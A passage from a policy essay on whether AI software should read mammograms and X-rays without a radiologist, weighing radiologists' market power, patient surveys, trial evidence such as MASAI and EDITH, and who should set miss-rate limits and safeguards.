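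A company can overcome this obstacle by accepting the risk itself. The company that sells IDx-DR promises to cover a clinic's losses from a wrong result if the clinic followed the instructions. Companies selling autonomous X-ray or mammography software could make the same offer, and whether they do would show how much they trust their products.

### Britain and other comparisons

Britain is a useful test because radiologists there have no exclusive right to read scans. Trained radiographers also report X-rays and read screening mammograms. If exclusivity were the main obstacle to autonomous AI, Britain should have adopted it before the United States. Britain also has a strong reason to save labour. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a 30% shortfall of radiologists there. Yet British regulations require a person to evaluate each X-ray, and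 the EDITH trial keeps a specialist reading every mammogram. Radiographers also have jobs to protect, but the British government was able to override radiologists' exclusivity and still kept a human reader.

The British example is harder to reconcile with the ACR's position on other professions. If Britain can rely on trained radiographers to report X-rays, the ACR needs evidence that American patients would be less safe with them. Market power is a good explanation of why the human reader in the United States has to be a physician, but a weaker one of why a human reader is required at all.

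Scandinavian screening programmes offer a test of whether fees matter, because radiologists on public salaries lose no fee when software takes over a read. If fees drive resistance to AI, these radiologists should resist it less. Stockholm and Copenhagen did replace one of their two readers with AI, and a radiologist led the MASAI trial, but both cities kept the other reader. In Norway, screening reads take up so little of breast radiologists' time that losing this work would hardly threaten anyone's job. The programmes' caution is easier to explain by the lack of a trial in which software reads alone, though salaried doctors may still care about their status and control over the work.

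Employers save money if they need fewer radiologists, so they should behave differently from radiologists who own their practices. Ward's *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?* reports that radiologists' share of practice ownership in the United States fell from 63% to 46% between 2012 and 2024, while private equity's share rose from 1% to 13%. If radiologist owners had been the main obstacle to job cuts, this shift should have led to fewer radiologist jobs. Employers are instead advertising thousands of vacancies. But they are bound by the same laws and payment rules as radiologist owners, so some may want to cut jobs and be unable to. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said publicly that he wants to cut radiologist jobs. Comparing AI use and staffing under different owners would be a better test than the national totals.

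If radiologists' market power decides how AI is used, autonomous AI should be easiest to introduce in countries with few radiologists, because a small group is unlikely to form a powerful lobby. Tuberculosis programmes in these countries do use software without a human reader, but the shortage of readers explains this equally well, and a laboratory test checks anyone the software flags. If radiologists' resistance were the main barrier, health ministries there would have good reason to extend autonomous AI beyond tuberculosis. Weak evidence, the cost of equipment and the lack of follow-up care are more likely obstacles.

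### Other groups with power over AI

AI's supporters have a rival model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), written by the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. It proposes a state licence for companies whose AI diagnoses or treats patients. *The AI Clinical Services Act* makes the market-power charge explicitly, saying that regulation should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". A state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, and private insurers could not refuse to cover medically necessary care because a licensed AI provider delivered it. The proposal also presumes that an AI service is allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk.

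According to the proposal's overview, restricting AI's scope would take a two-thirds vote of a new board, but in the bill itself the board is advisory and a state official has final authority over licences. The overview also lists certainty for investors as a benefit, so radiologists aren't the only group with money at stake. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, an organisation that circulates model bills among American state legislators, defines fully autonomous AI in the same words as the proposal. Federal law would still prevent a state from letting software clear mammograms on its own.

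The Cicero Institute argues that when insurers don't pay for AI, companies turn to charging patients directly, which excludes people who can't afford it. RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres that owns the AI company DeepHealth, has offered women an AI analysis of their mammogram for an extra $40. If 3,000 of 10,000 women paid, RadNet would collect $120,000 on top of its usual fees. It earns this money by adding AI to the radiologist's reading, so it has little reason to remove the radiologist while insurers pay for that reading. The arrangement also suggests that radiologists are not the only ones who decide how AI is sold.

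Health insurers can reduce radiologists' work by refusing to pay for scans, and some use AI to help decide whether to pay. AuntMinnie's *ACR tracks wave of state radiology AI legislation* counted seven bills in five states that would restrict this use of AI, including one in Minnesota that would ban AI from reviews of whether care is necessary. The ACR publicised the bills and offered to help state radiology societies that were considering legislation on AI in healthcare. Here, too, a rule requiring human review would protect radiologists' business as well as protecting patients from AI mistakes.

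### Who keeps the savings

In an opinion piece that Ward reports, Heathcote Ruthven and Christoph Agten argue that most of what AI saves will go to employers, AI vendors and private-equity firms. If radiologists controlled the terms of use, they should be able to keep most of it themselves. Salaries are a practice's largest expense, so once software matches radiologists' accuracy, owners will want to employ fewer of them, and radiologists' high pay adds to that incentive.

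Their piece is a forecast, and radiologists' rising pay doesn't yet support it. But it describes a difference between practice owners and employees that average pay conceals. A radiologist who owns a practice and reads 20% more scans in a day keeps much of the extra income, while an employee on a fixed salary may have to read the extra scans for the same pay.

A law requiring a radiologist's signature may not protect radiologists' pay. Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote an imagined job description for a radiologist in 2035, without using a statistical model. Korchi expects AI to create more demand and more jobs, while Beger, who works for GE HealthCare, expects fewer but better jobs. Agten describes a profession split into three groups: highly paid specialists, radiologists who perform procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI results. The software still needs human approval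 in his version, but the remote workers earn little more than trainees.

In a Canadian example in McGill Delve, radiologist Rafat Zand imagines that the fee for approving a normal visa X-ray eventually falls from $10 to $0.50, and calculates that radiologists' income from this work would drop by 93%. His total cost of $14,875 a year for 25,000 X-rays appears to leave out the vendor. If the vendor still charged the $1 per normal X-ray that he assumed for the first year, it would collect about $24,750, more than the radiologists, and the public would still save about 84%. Zand supports the change, provided that radiologists are paid more for complex scans, so the profession is not united in defending every read.

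### The forecasts of Hinton and Amodei

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, they earn more, and employers can't find enough of them. If training programmes had taken his advice, the country would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists, assuming it lost five years of graduates at about 1,000 a year. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had meant only image analysis.

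He was partly right about image analysis. Some software outperforms most radiologists on particular findings, although radiologists still scored higher than general-purpose models on the second version of Radiology's Last Exam. But he was wrong to infer the future of a whole job from one task. *Reconfiguring work*, a 2026 critique of such forecasts, makes this objection, noting that radiologists also relate findings to the patient's history, manage uncertainty and advise other doctors.

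In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans and that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*. He acknowledged that the number of radiologists had not fallen, and said they now walk patients through their scans. The Dallas radiologist Ben White replied that the technical part of the job hadn't meaningfully changed.

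The available measurements support White. In the two small studies that Langlotz averaged, radiologists spent most of their time on scans and only 0.2% of it communicating with patients. Those studies predate the latest tools, but even Northwestern's drafting model cut reporting time by less than a sixth. If AI had taken over the technical work, radiologists would need little more time than it takes to sign a report.

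Employment figures alone can't show whether market power saved radiologists' jobs. Rules that require radiologists would keep them employed, but so could growing demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, Mousa writes, faster results led doctors to order more scans. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

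Langlotz expects something similar with AI. His central estimate is that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33% in five years, with a range from 14% to 49%. He concludes that growth in imaging will probably more than offset the reduction. Offsetting a 33% cut would take about 49% more work in five years (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.49). The table shows how the hours needed would change under two rates of growth. The lower rate continues the recent rise in caseloads, and the higher rate assumes that imaging doubles every ten years, as CT, MRI and similar scans nearly did in the past decade.

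| Growth in imaging over five years | AI saves 14% | AI saves 33% | AI saves 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1% more hours | 21% fewer | 40% fewer |
| 41% | 22% more hours | 5% fewer | 28% fewer |

If Langlotz's central estimate is right, job losses are therefore more plausible than his conclusion suggests. The current shortage of radiologists would absorb some of the reduction. He also says his estimates are at the upper end of what is likely, because few organisations will adopt every tool, and he expects resistance to letting AI clear normal scans by itself.

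That resistance could matter a great deal. Multiplying Langlotz's assumptions for X-rays gives a 55% saving in reading time if software can clear normal scans alone, but only 26% if a radiologist must read them all. For mammograms, the figures are 62% and 23%, so requiring a human reader would double the hours radiologists spend on them compared with letting software clear the normal ones. The requirement wastes little time while nobody has shown that software can safely read alone. If a trial showed that it can, the requirement would waste many hours, and radiologists would have much more to lose by giving it up.

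## Who should set the terms of use

Even if a trial showed that software could safely clear normal scans, someone would have to decide whether to allow it. Radiologists have a financial reason to oppose it, and the hospitals and companies that favor it would profit from it. No one who could make the decision is at once neutral, well informed and answerable to patients, so it makes sense to consider each decision separately.

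### Facts and value judgements

Evidence can settle part of each decision, but never all of it.

| Decision | What evidence can settle | What remains a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable miss rate | How many cancers each arrangement misses | How many extra misses a shorter wait would justify |
| Reading arrangement | Cancers found, false alarms and hours worked | Whether patients are owed a human reader even if software does as well |
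| Evidence required | How large a harm a given study could overlook | How long to wait for a better study |
| When to switch off | How quickly a fault shows up | How many needless shutdowns are worth one fault caught early |
| What patients are told | What they want to know | Whether they may refuse |
| Who gains from savings | How much the change saves | How to divide the money |

British breast screening already rests on a judgement of this kind. A 2012 review led by Sir Michael Marmot, summarised in the UK National Screening Committee's *Breast cancer*, estimated that the programme prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, and that for every death prevented, doctors treat about three women (about 3,900 a year) for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Marmot concluded that screening should continue. Someone could accept his figures and still disagree, and training in radiology would not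 resolve that disagreement.

The candidates differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and whether they would ever find out that they had been wrong.

| Candidate | Knows most about | Financial interest | Answers to | Sees missed cancers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' societies | How readings go wrong | Keeping paid work | Members | Partly, through registries |
| Hospitals | Local machines, staff and queues | Lower staff costs | Boards, courts, sometimes voters | Too few to measure |
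| AI companies | The software | Sales | Investors, regulators, courts | Only if hospitals share outcomes |
| Device regulators | Evidence on each product | Small, though companies pay fees | Governments | Mostly through reports of harm |
| Payers | Costs | Lower spending | Voters or shareholders | If the patient stays with them |
| Public screening committees | Benefits and harms of a whole programme | Small | Ministers | Yes, where registries record them |
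| Patients | What a miss or a false alarm means to them | Fees and taxes | Nobody | Only their own |

### The case for radiologists

Radiologists know about failures that a hospital executive might never think of. In their 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies asked regulators to distinguish between advisory, semi-automated and automated tools, and to demand more evidence and a longer record of real use as autonomy increases. They wanted robust monitoring in place before any autonomous tool is put to use, and a simple way to turn the tool off. They also suggested catching faults sooner than monitoring can by running a second AI tool on the same images, or by checking whether a new image resembles the training images.

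A company could in principle meet those conditions, but the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) took a stricter position. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) called for a "human in the loop", and a month later the college wrote that humans must stay involved "no matter how advanced the AI" (RANZCR, 2024). Its reason was that even a small mistake by an AI system can have serious consequences, for example in diagnosing cancer. A small mistake by a radiologist can too, which is a reason to compare AI with radiologists. Taken literally, the college's rule would apply however well AI performed in trials. Patients may well share the preference for human involvement, but radiologists have no special authority to make that choice for them.

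Britain's Royal College of Radiologists is more open to autonomous AI. In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), the college called it "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" but accepted that it could play a greater role in time.

RANZCR consulted outsiders on its draft, including surgeons. In its *RANZCR Letter on Artificial Intelligence*, the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons welcomed "profession-led implementation" and raised concerns about liability, insurance premiums, patient privacy and the loss of surgical skills. These concerns are sensible, but they are mostly doctors' concerns.

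The American surgeon Robin Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, argues that professional rules can lock in worse care. If a medical board writes "AI assists, the human decides" into its rules, she says, it mandates the arrangement that misses more cancers. She cites the MASAI trial, but it doesn't support her argument, because its radiologists made every decision with AI's help and would have complied with such a rule. Her worry would be justified if a later trial showed that software alone did better and the rule stayed in force.

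### The case for hospitals, companies and payers

Hospital managers see the women who are waiting for mammograms. Mitchell Katz, who wants AI to clear scans in New York's public hospitals, can fairly say that requiring a radiologist to read every mammogram does nothing for a woman who can't get a mammogram at all. But the savings appear in a hospital's budget this year, while the missed cancers appear over several years, perhaps at another hospital. Managers also control the pace of work. Blackstone cites an experiment in which five radiologists missed major findings on 6 of 60 CT scans at their normal pace and on 16 of 60 at twice the pace. A hospital could use the time AI saves to push radiologists to read faster, and rules that cover only the software wouldn't prevent that.

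Companies know their software best, and one that supplies many hospitals can spot a fault that no single hospital would notice. Vara makes roughly this case for monitoring its own tool. Harrison.ai complains that slow review keeps useful functions away from American patients. Both companies could be right and still have a reason to favour a threshold that clears more scans, since that saves the customer more. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that some health professionals worry about vendors "marking their own homework". The college wants a single national monitoring system through which staff could report errors and quickly hear about problems elsewhere.

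Some economists would leave more to the market. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing held back new technology and new ways of organising care, and wanted to abolish it. On this view, a clinic could sell a cheap reading by software alongside a more expensive one by a radiologist, and clinics that missed too many cancers would lose customers and lawsuits. The Cicero Institute's model law keeps a licence but reflects the same suspicion of professional barriers.

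Patients can't judge the quality of the scan readings they buy. A woman whose mammogram is wrongly read as normal may feel well for two years, so her friends have no reason to avoid the clinic. Patient choice could still work if clinics had to publish their miss rates and someone outside the clinics checked the figures.

Payers that also cover treatment can consider more of the costs than hospitals can. Suppose software clears 10,000 mammograms and misses three cancers that a radiologist would have found. At Swedish reading speed and average American radiologist pay, the hospital saves about $115,000, before paying for the software. Blackstone cites costs in the two years after diagnosis of about $97,000 for breast cancer found at stage I or II and $183,000 at stage IV. If two of the three missed cancers were found at stage IV instead of stage I or II, the extra treatment would cost $172,000,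 more than the hospital saved. Most missed cancers would probably be found before stage IV, so this is a pessimistic case. But an American insurer may not count the extra cost, because the patient could have changed insurers by then.

Khashayar Rafat Zand, the Canadian radiologist who favours autonomous reading of normal X-rays, wants public payers to lead. He argues in McGill Delve that governments should start pilots without waiting for perfect data, but should require full records of missed findings, drift and bias, and publish them. He would reserve a fixed share of the savings, such as 15%, for retraining staff. In his example of 25,000 visa X-rays a year, that share would eventually be a little over $30,000 after accounting for the vendor's fee.

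### What patients accept

Most women surveyed accept AI as an addition to a radiologist but not as a replacement. In a Dutch survey covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Most Women Reject AI as the Only Interpreter of Their Mammograms*, 78% were not comfortable with AI alone. Among 518 women in Texas, 4% were comfortable with AI alone and about 71% with AI as a second reader, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *A small percentage of Women Trust AI Alone to Interpret Mammograms* (2025).

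Survey summaries can hide the difference between accepting AI alone and accepting it as a second reader. HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation* reports that 74% of respondents accepted AI "alone or as a second reader". Because that figure combines the two, readers can learn almost nothing from it about support for AI alone. In the same survey, patients of a safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay, were less likely to accept AI than patients of an academic hospital, but more likely to rate it as at least as good as a radiologist at detecting cancer. So distrust of AI doesn't always come from doubts about its accuracy, and better accuracy figures may not remove it.

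The largest survey had similar results. Researchers wrote to more than 84,000 women screened in Norway and got 8,355 replies, according to Radiology Business' *Most women view mammography AI positively but still want human readers involved*. Of the respondents, 64% would join a study in which AI supported the readers' decisions and 55% would join one in which it did triage. Nine in ten women didn't answer, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Respondents' most common main concern was that machines would take over and human contact would suffer (30%), followed by missed cancers (25%), according to AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies*. Women in organised screening seldom meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram, so some of the contact they fear losing is with the technologist, whom this kind of AI wouldn't replace.

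None of these figures shows what women would choose if the alternative were a long wait, or if a trial had found that software missed fewer cancers. A programme could ask a small group of women, after giving them time to study the evidence and question experts.

In a survey covered in Hoodline's *Dallas Women Give AI Mammograms a Maybe* (2026), about 74% of women thought clinics should tell them or ask for consent before using AI. Telling them costs little, but letting them refuse could eliminate most of the savings. If software could clear half of all mammograms without a human reader, but 78% of women insisted on one, it would save 11% of reads instead of 50%. Fewer women would probably refuse in practice than in a survey, but a hospital that relied on their silence would be saving money by not asking them.

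### How the British committee decides

The UK National Screening Committee, an expert body, advises ministers in all four UK countries on screening. Its *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) list public health specialists, a geneticist, a health economist, an expert on tests and a member who represents patients and the public. The committee also has a task group on AI, with clinicians, AI experts and members of the public.

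The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), which the committee has since replaced, required anyone proposing a major change to say which step would change, supply published evidence and chart what would happen to the women at each stage. The committee then asked whether the software would find the same kinds of cancer as the present readers, in about the same proportions. If so, evidence of accuracy could be enough. Otherwise, the committee also wanted to see interval cancers or longer-term outcomes, because the additional cancers might be harmless. Software that performed as it did in PRAIM, where more than half of the additional cancers were in situ, would have needed this further evidence.

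The guidance also required accuracy studies to use ordinary British screening mammograms that had played no part in training the software, and to compare the software with two readers plus arbitration. Each study had to be large enough for even the lower end of the confidence interval to be acceptable, for both sensitivity and specificity. The guidance gave no number for "acceptable", which left the committee to make that value judgement out of public view.

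The UK National Screening Committee first reviewed the evidence in 2020 and held a three-month public consultation. In 2021 it concluded that humans were still better at spotting possible cancers (*More work to do before we know if AI is safe*, 2021). A year later it said it wanted prospective studies (*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, 2022). Studies of past mammograms would not be enough, because researchers can't verify every woman's result in the same way, and neither would laboratory tests, because radiologists read differently in them. In May 2023 the committee invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective study (UK National Screening Committee, 2023).

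That work led to EDITH, which began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The researchers randomise whole clinic days and will compare the cost of two human readers with the cost of using AI as the second reader or for triage, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. They will also record how women and staff feel about AI, according to the University of Warwick's (2026) information for the women invited. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

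The process is careful and slow. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment should take about three years. British women are invited for screening every three years, so if the researchers wait for every interval cancer, the full results will come in about 2032, eleven years after the committee asked for more evidence. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a forecast that Britain's shortage of radiologists will grow from 30% to 40% by 2028. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, and if AI raised detection as much as it did in MASAI, radiologists would find nearly 3,000 more cancers annually. Nobody knows how many of those cancers would have caused harm, so delay could be leading to deaths or sparing women needless surgery.

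The committee also has conflicts of interest. *Expert commentators*, from NICE, the British body that assesses treatments, lists the roles of Sian Taylor-Phillips, a professor at Warwick. She wrote the committee's position statement, served unpaid on its AI task group and was commissioned to evaluate mammography AI for it. Warwick now co-leads EDITH. None of this is improper, and few people have the expertise, but those who help write a standard shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether a study meets it.

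### The American split

No American body has the same job. The FDA decides what companies may sell, federal law requires a physician to interpret mammograms, states license the physicians, and insurers decide what they will pay for. Each can block autonomous reading, but none can approve it alone, and none has to consider whether the whole arrangement would leave women better off. The closest equivalent, the US Preventive Services Task Force, recommends who should be screened and how often, but not how the images should be read.

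The split lets a hospital or a state try something that a national committee would refuse, and others can learn from the result, but only if somebody collects the outcomes. A committee with Britain's evidence rules would probably have kept Medicare from paying for the older computer-aided detection software before large studies had tested it, but it might also have delayed a tool that worked.

### A hospital short of radiologists

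Suppose 20,000 women are due for screening at a hospital each year, one radiologist reads each mammogram, and the hospital has enough radiologists to read only 15,000. At the American detection rate, about 26 of the 5,000 women left out have a cancer that screening would find. The hospital wants software to clear the half of all mammograms that it scores lowest. Assume that for every 10,000 it clears, it misses three cancers that a radiologist would have found.

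Clearing half would therefore miss about three cancers a year. Clearing a quarter would be enough to end the shortage and would miss one or two at most. Clearing the other quarter would only reduce the need for radiologists the hospital already has. Alternatively, the hospital might buy the time from a remote reading service, since reading 5,000 mammograms takes only about 170 hours. Whether it can is worth checking before anyone debates an acceptable miss rate.

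| Who decides | Probable answer | What they would probably overlook | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologists' society | A radiologist reads everything | The 26 women with undiagnosed cancer | People who earn money from reads advise but don't vote |
| The hospital and the vendor, by contract | Software clears half | Missed cancers that surface later or elsewhere | Published miss rates and an independent audit |
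| A public committee | Wait for a trial | The cost of waiting, which is highest where radiologists are scarcest | Time-limited permission, with results collected |

The safeguards work only on a large enough scale, because one hospital's audit would find too few missed cancers to support a conclusion. If 20 such hospitals each cleared 5,000 mammograms a year, outside radiologists could reread a tenth of the total, or 10,000. They would expect to find about three cancers if the assumed miss rate was right and about 30 if it was ten times too low, so a serious failure would show within a year. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would be added to the count later.

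A permission would have to last about three years, to allow one year of clearing and two of follow-up. It should then lapse unless the committee renews it. The British guidance warned that replacing staff could have an "irrevocable impact" on capacity, and called for proof of continuing effectiveness before the health service moved anyone to other work. A professional rule that requires a human reader should also expire, so that radiologists have to defend it against the latest evidence.

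For this hospital, a public committee should set the maximum miss rate, the evidence required and what women are told, because those decisions mainly affect people who take no part in the hospital's negotiations. Radiologists should advise the committee and do the audit. The hospital should choose a threshold within the committee's limit and be free to switch the software off without the vendor's consent. The vendor should supply its data and accept liability for faults in the software. Any savings should go first to the women still waiting for a mammogram. This division gives the committee a lot of power, and someone who trusts markets or local doctors more than public bodies could reasonably prefer a different one. In the United States, a state could already set up such a committee, but Congress would have to change the law before software could clear any mammogram.
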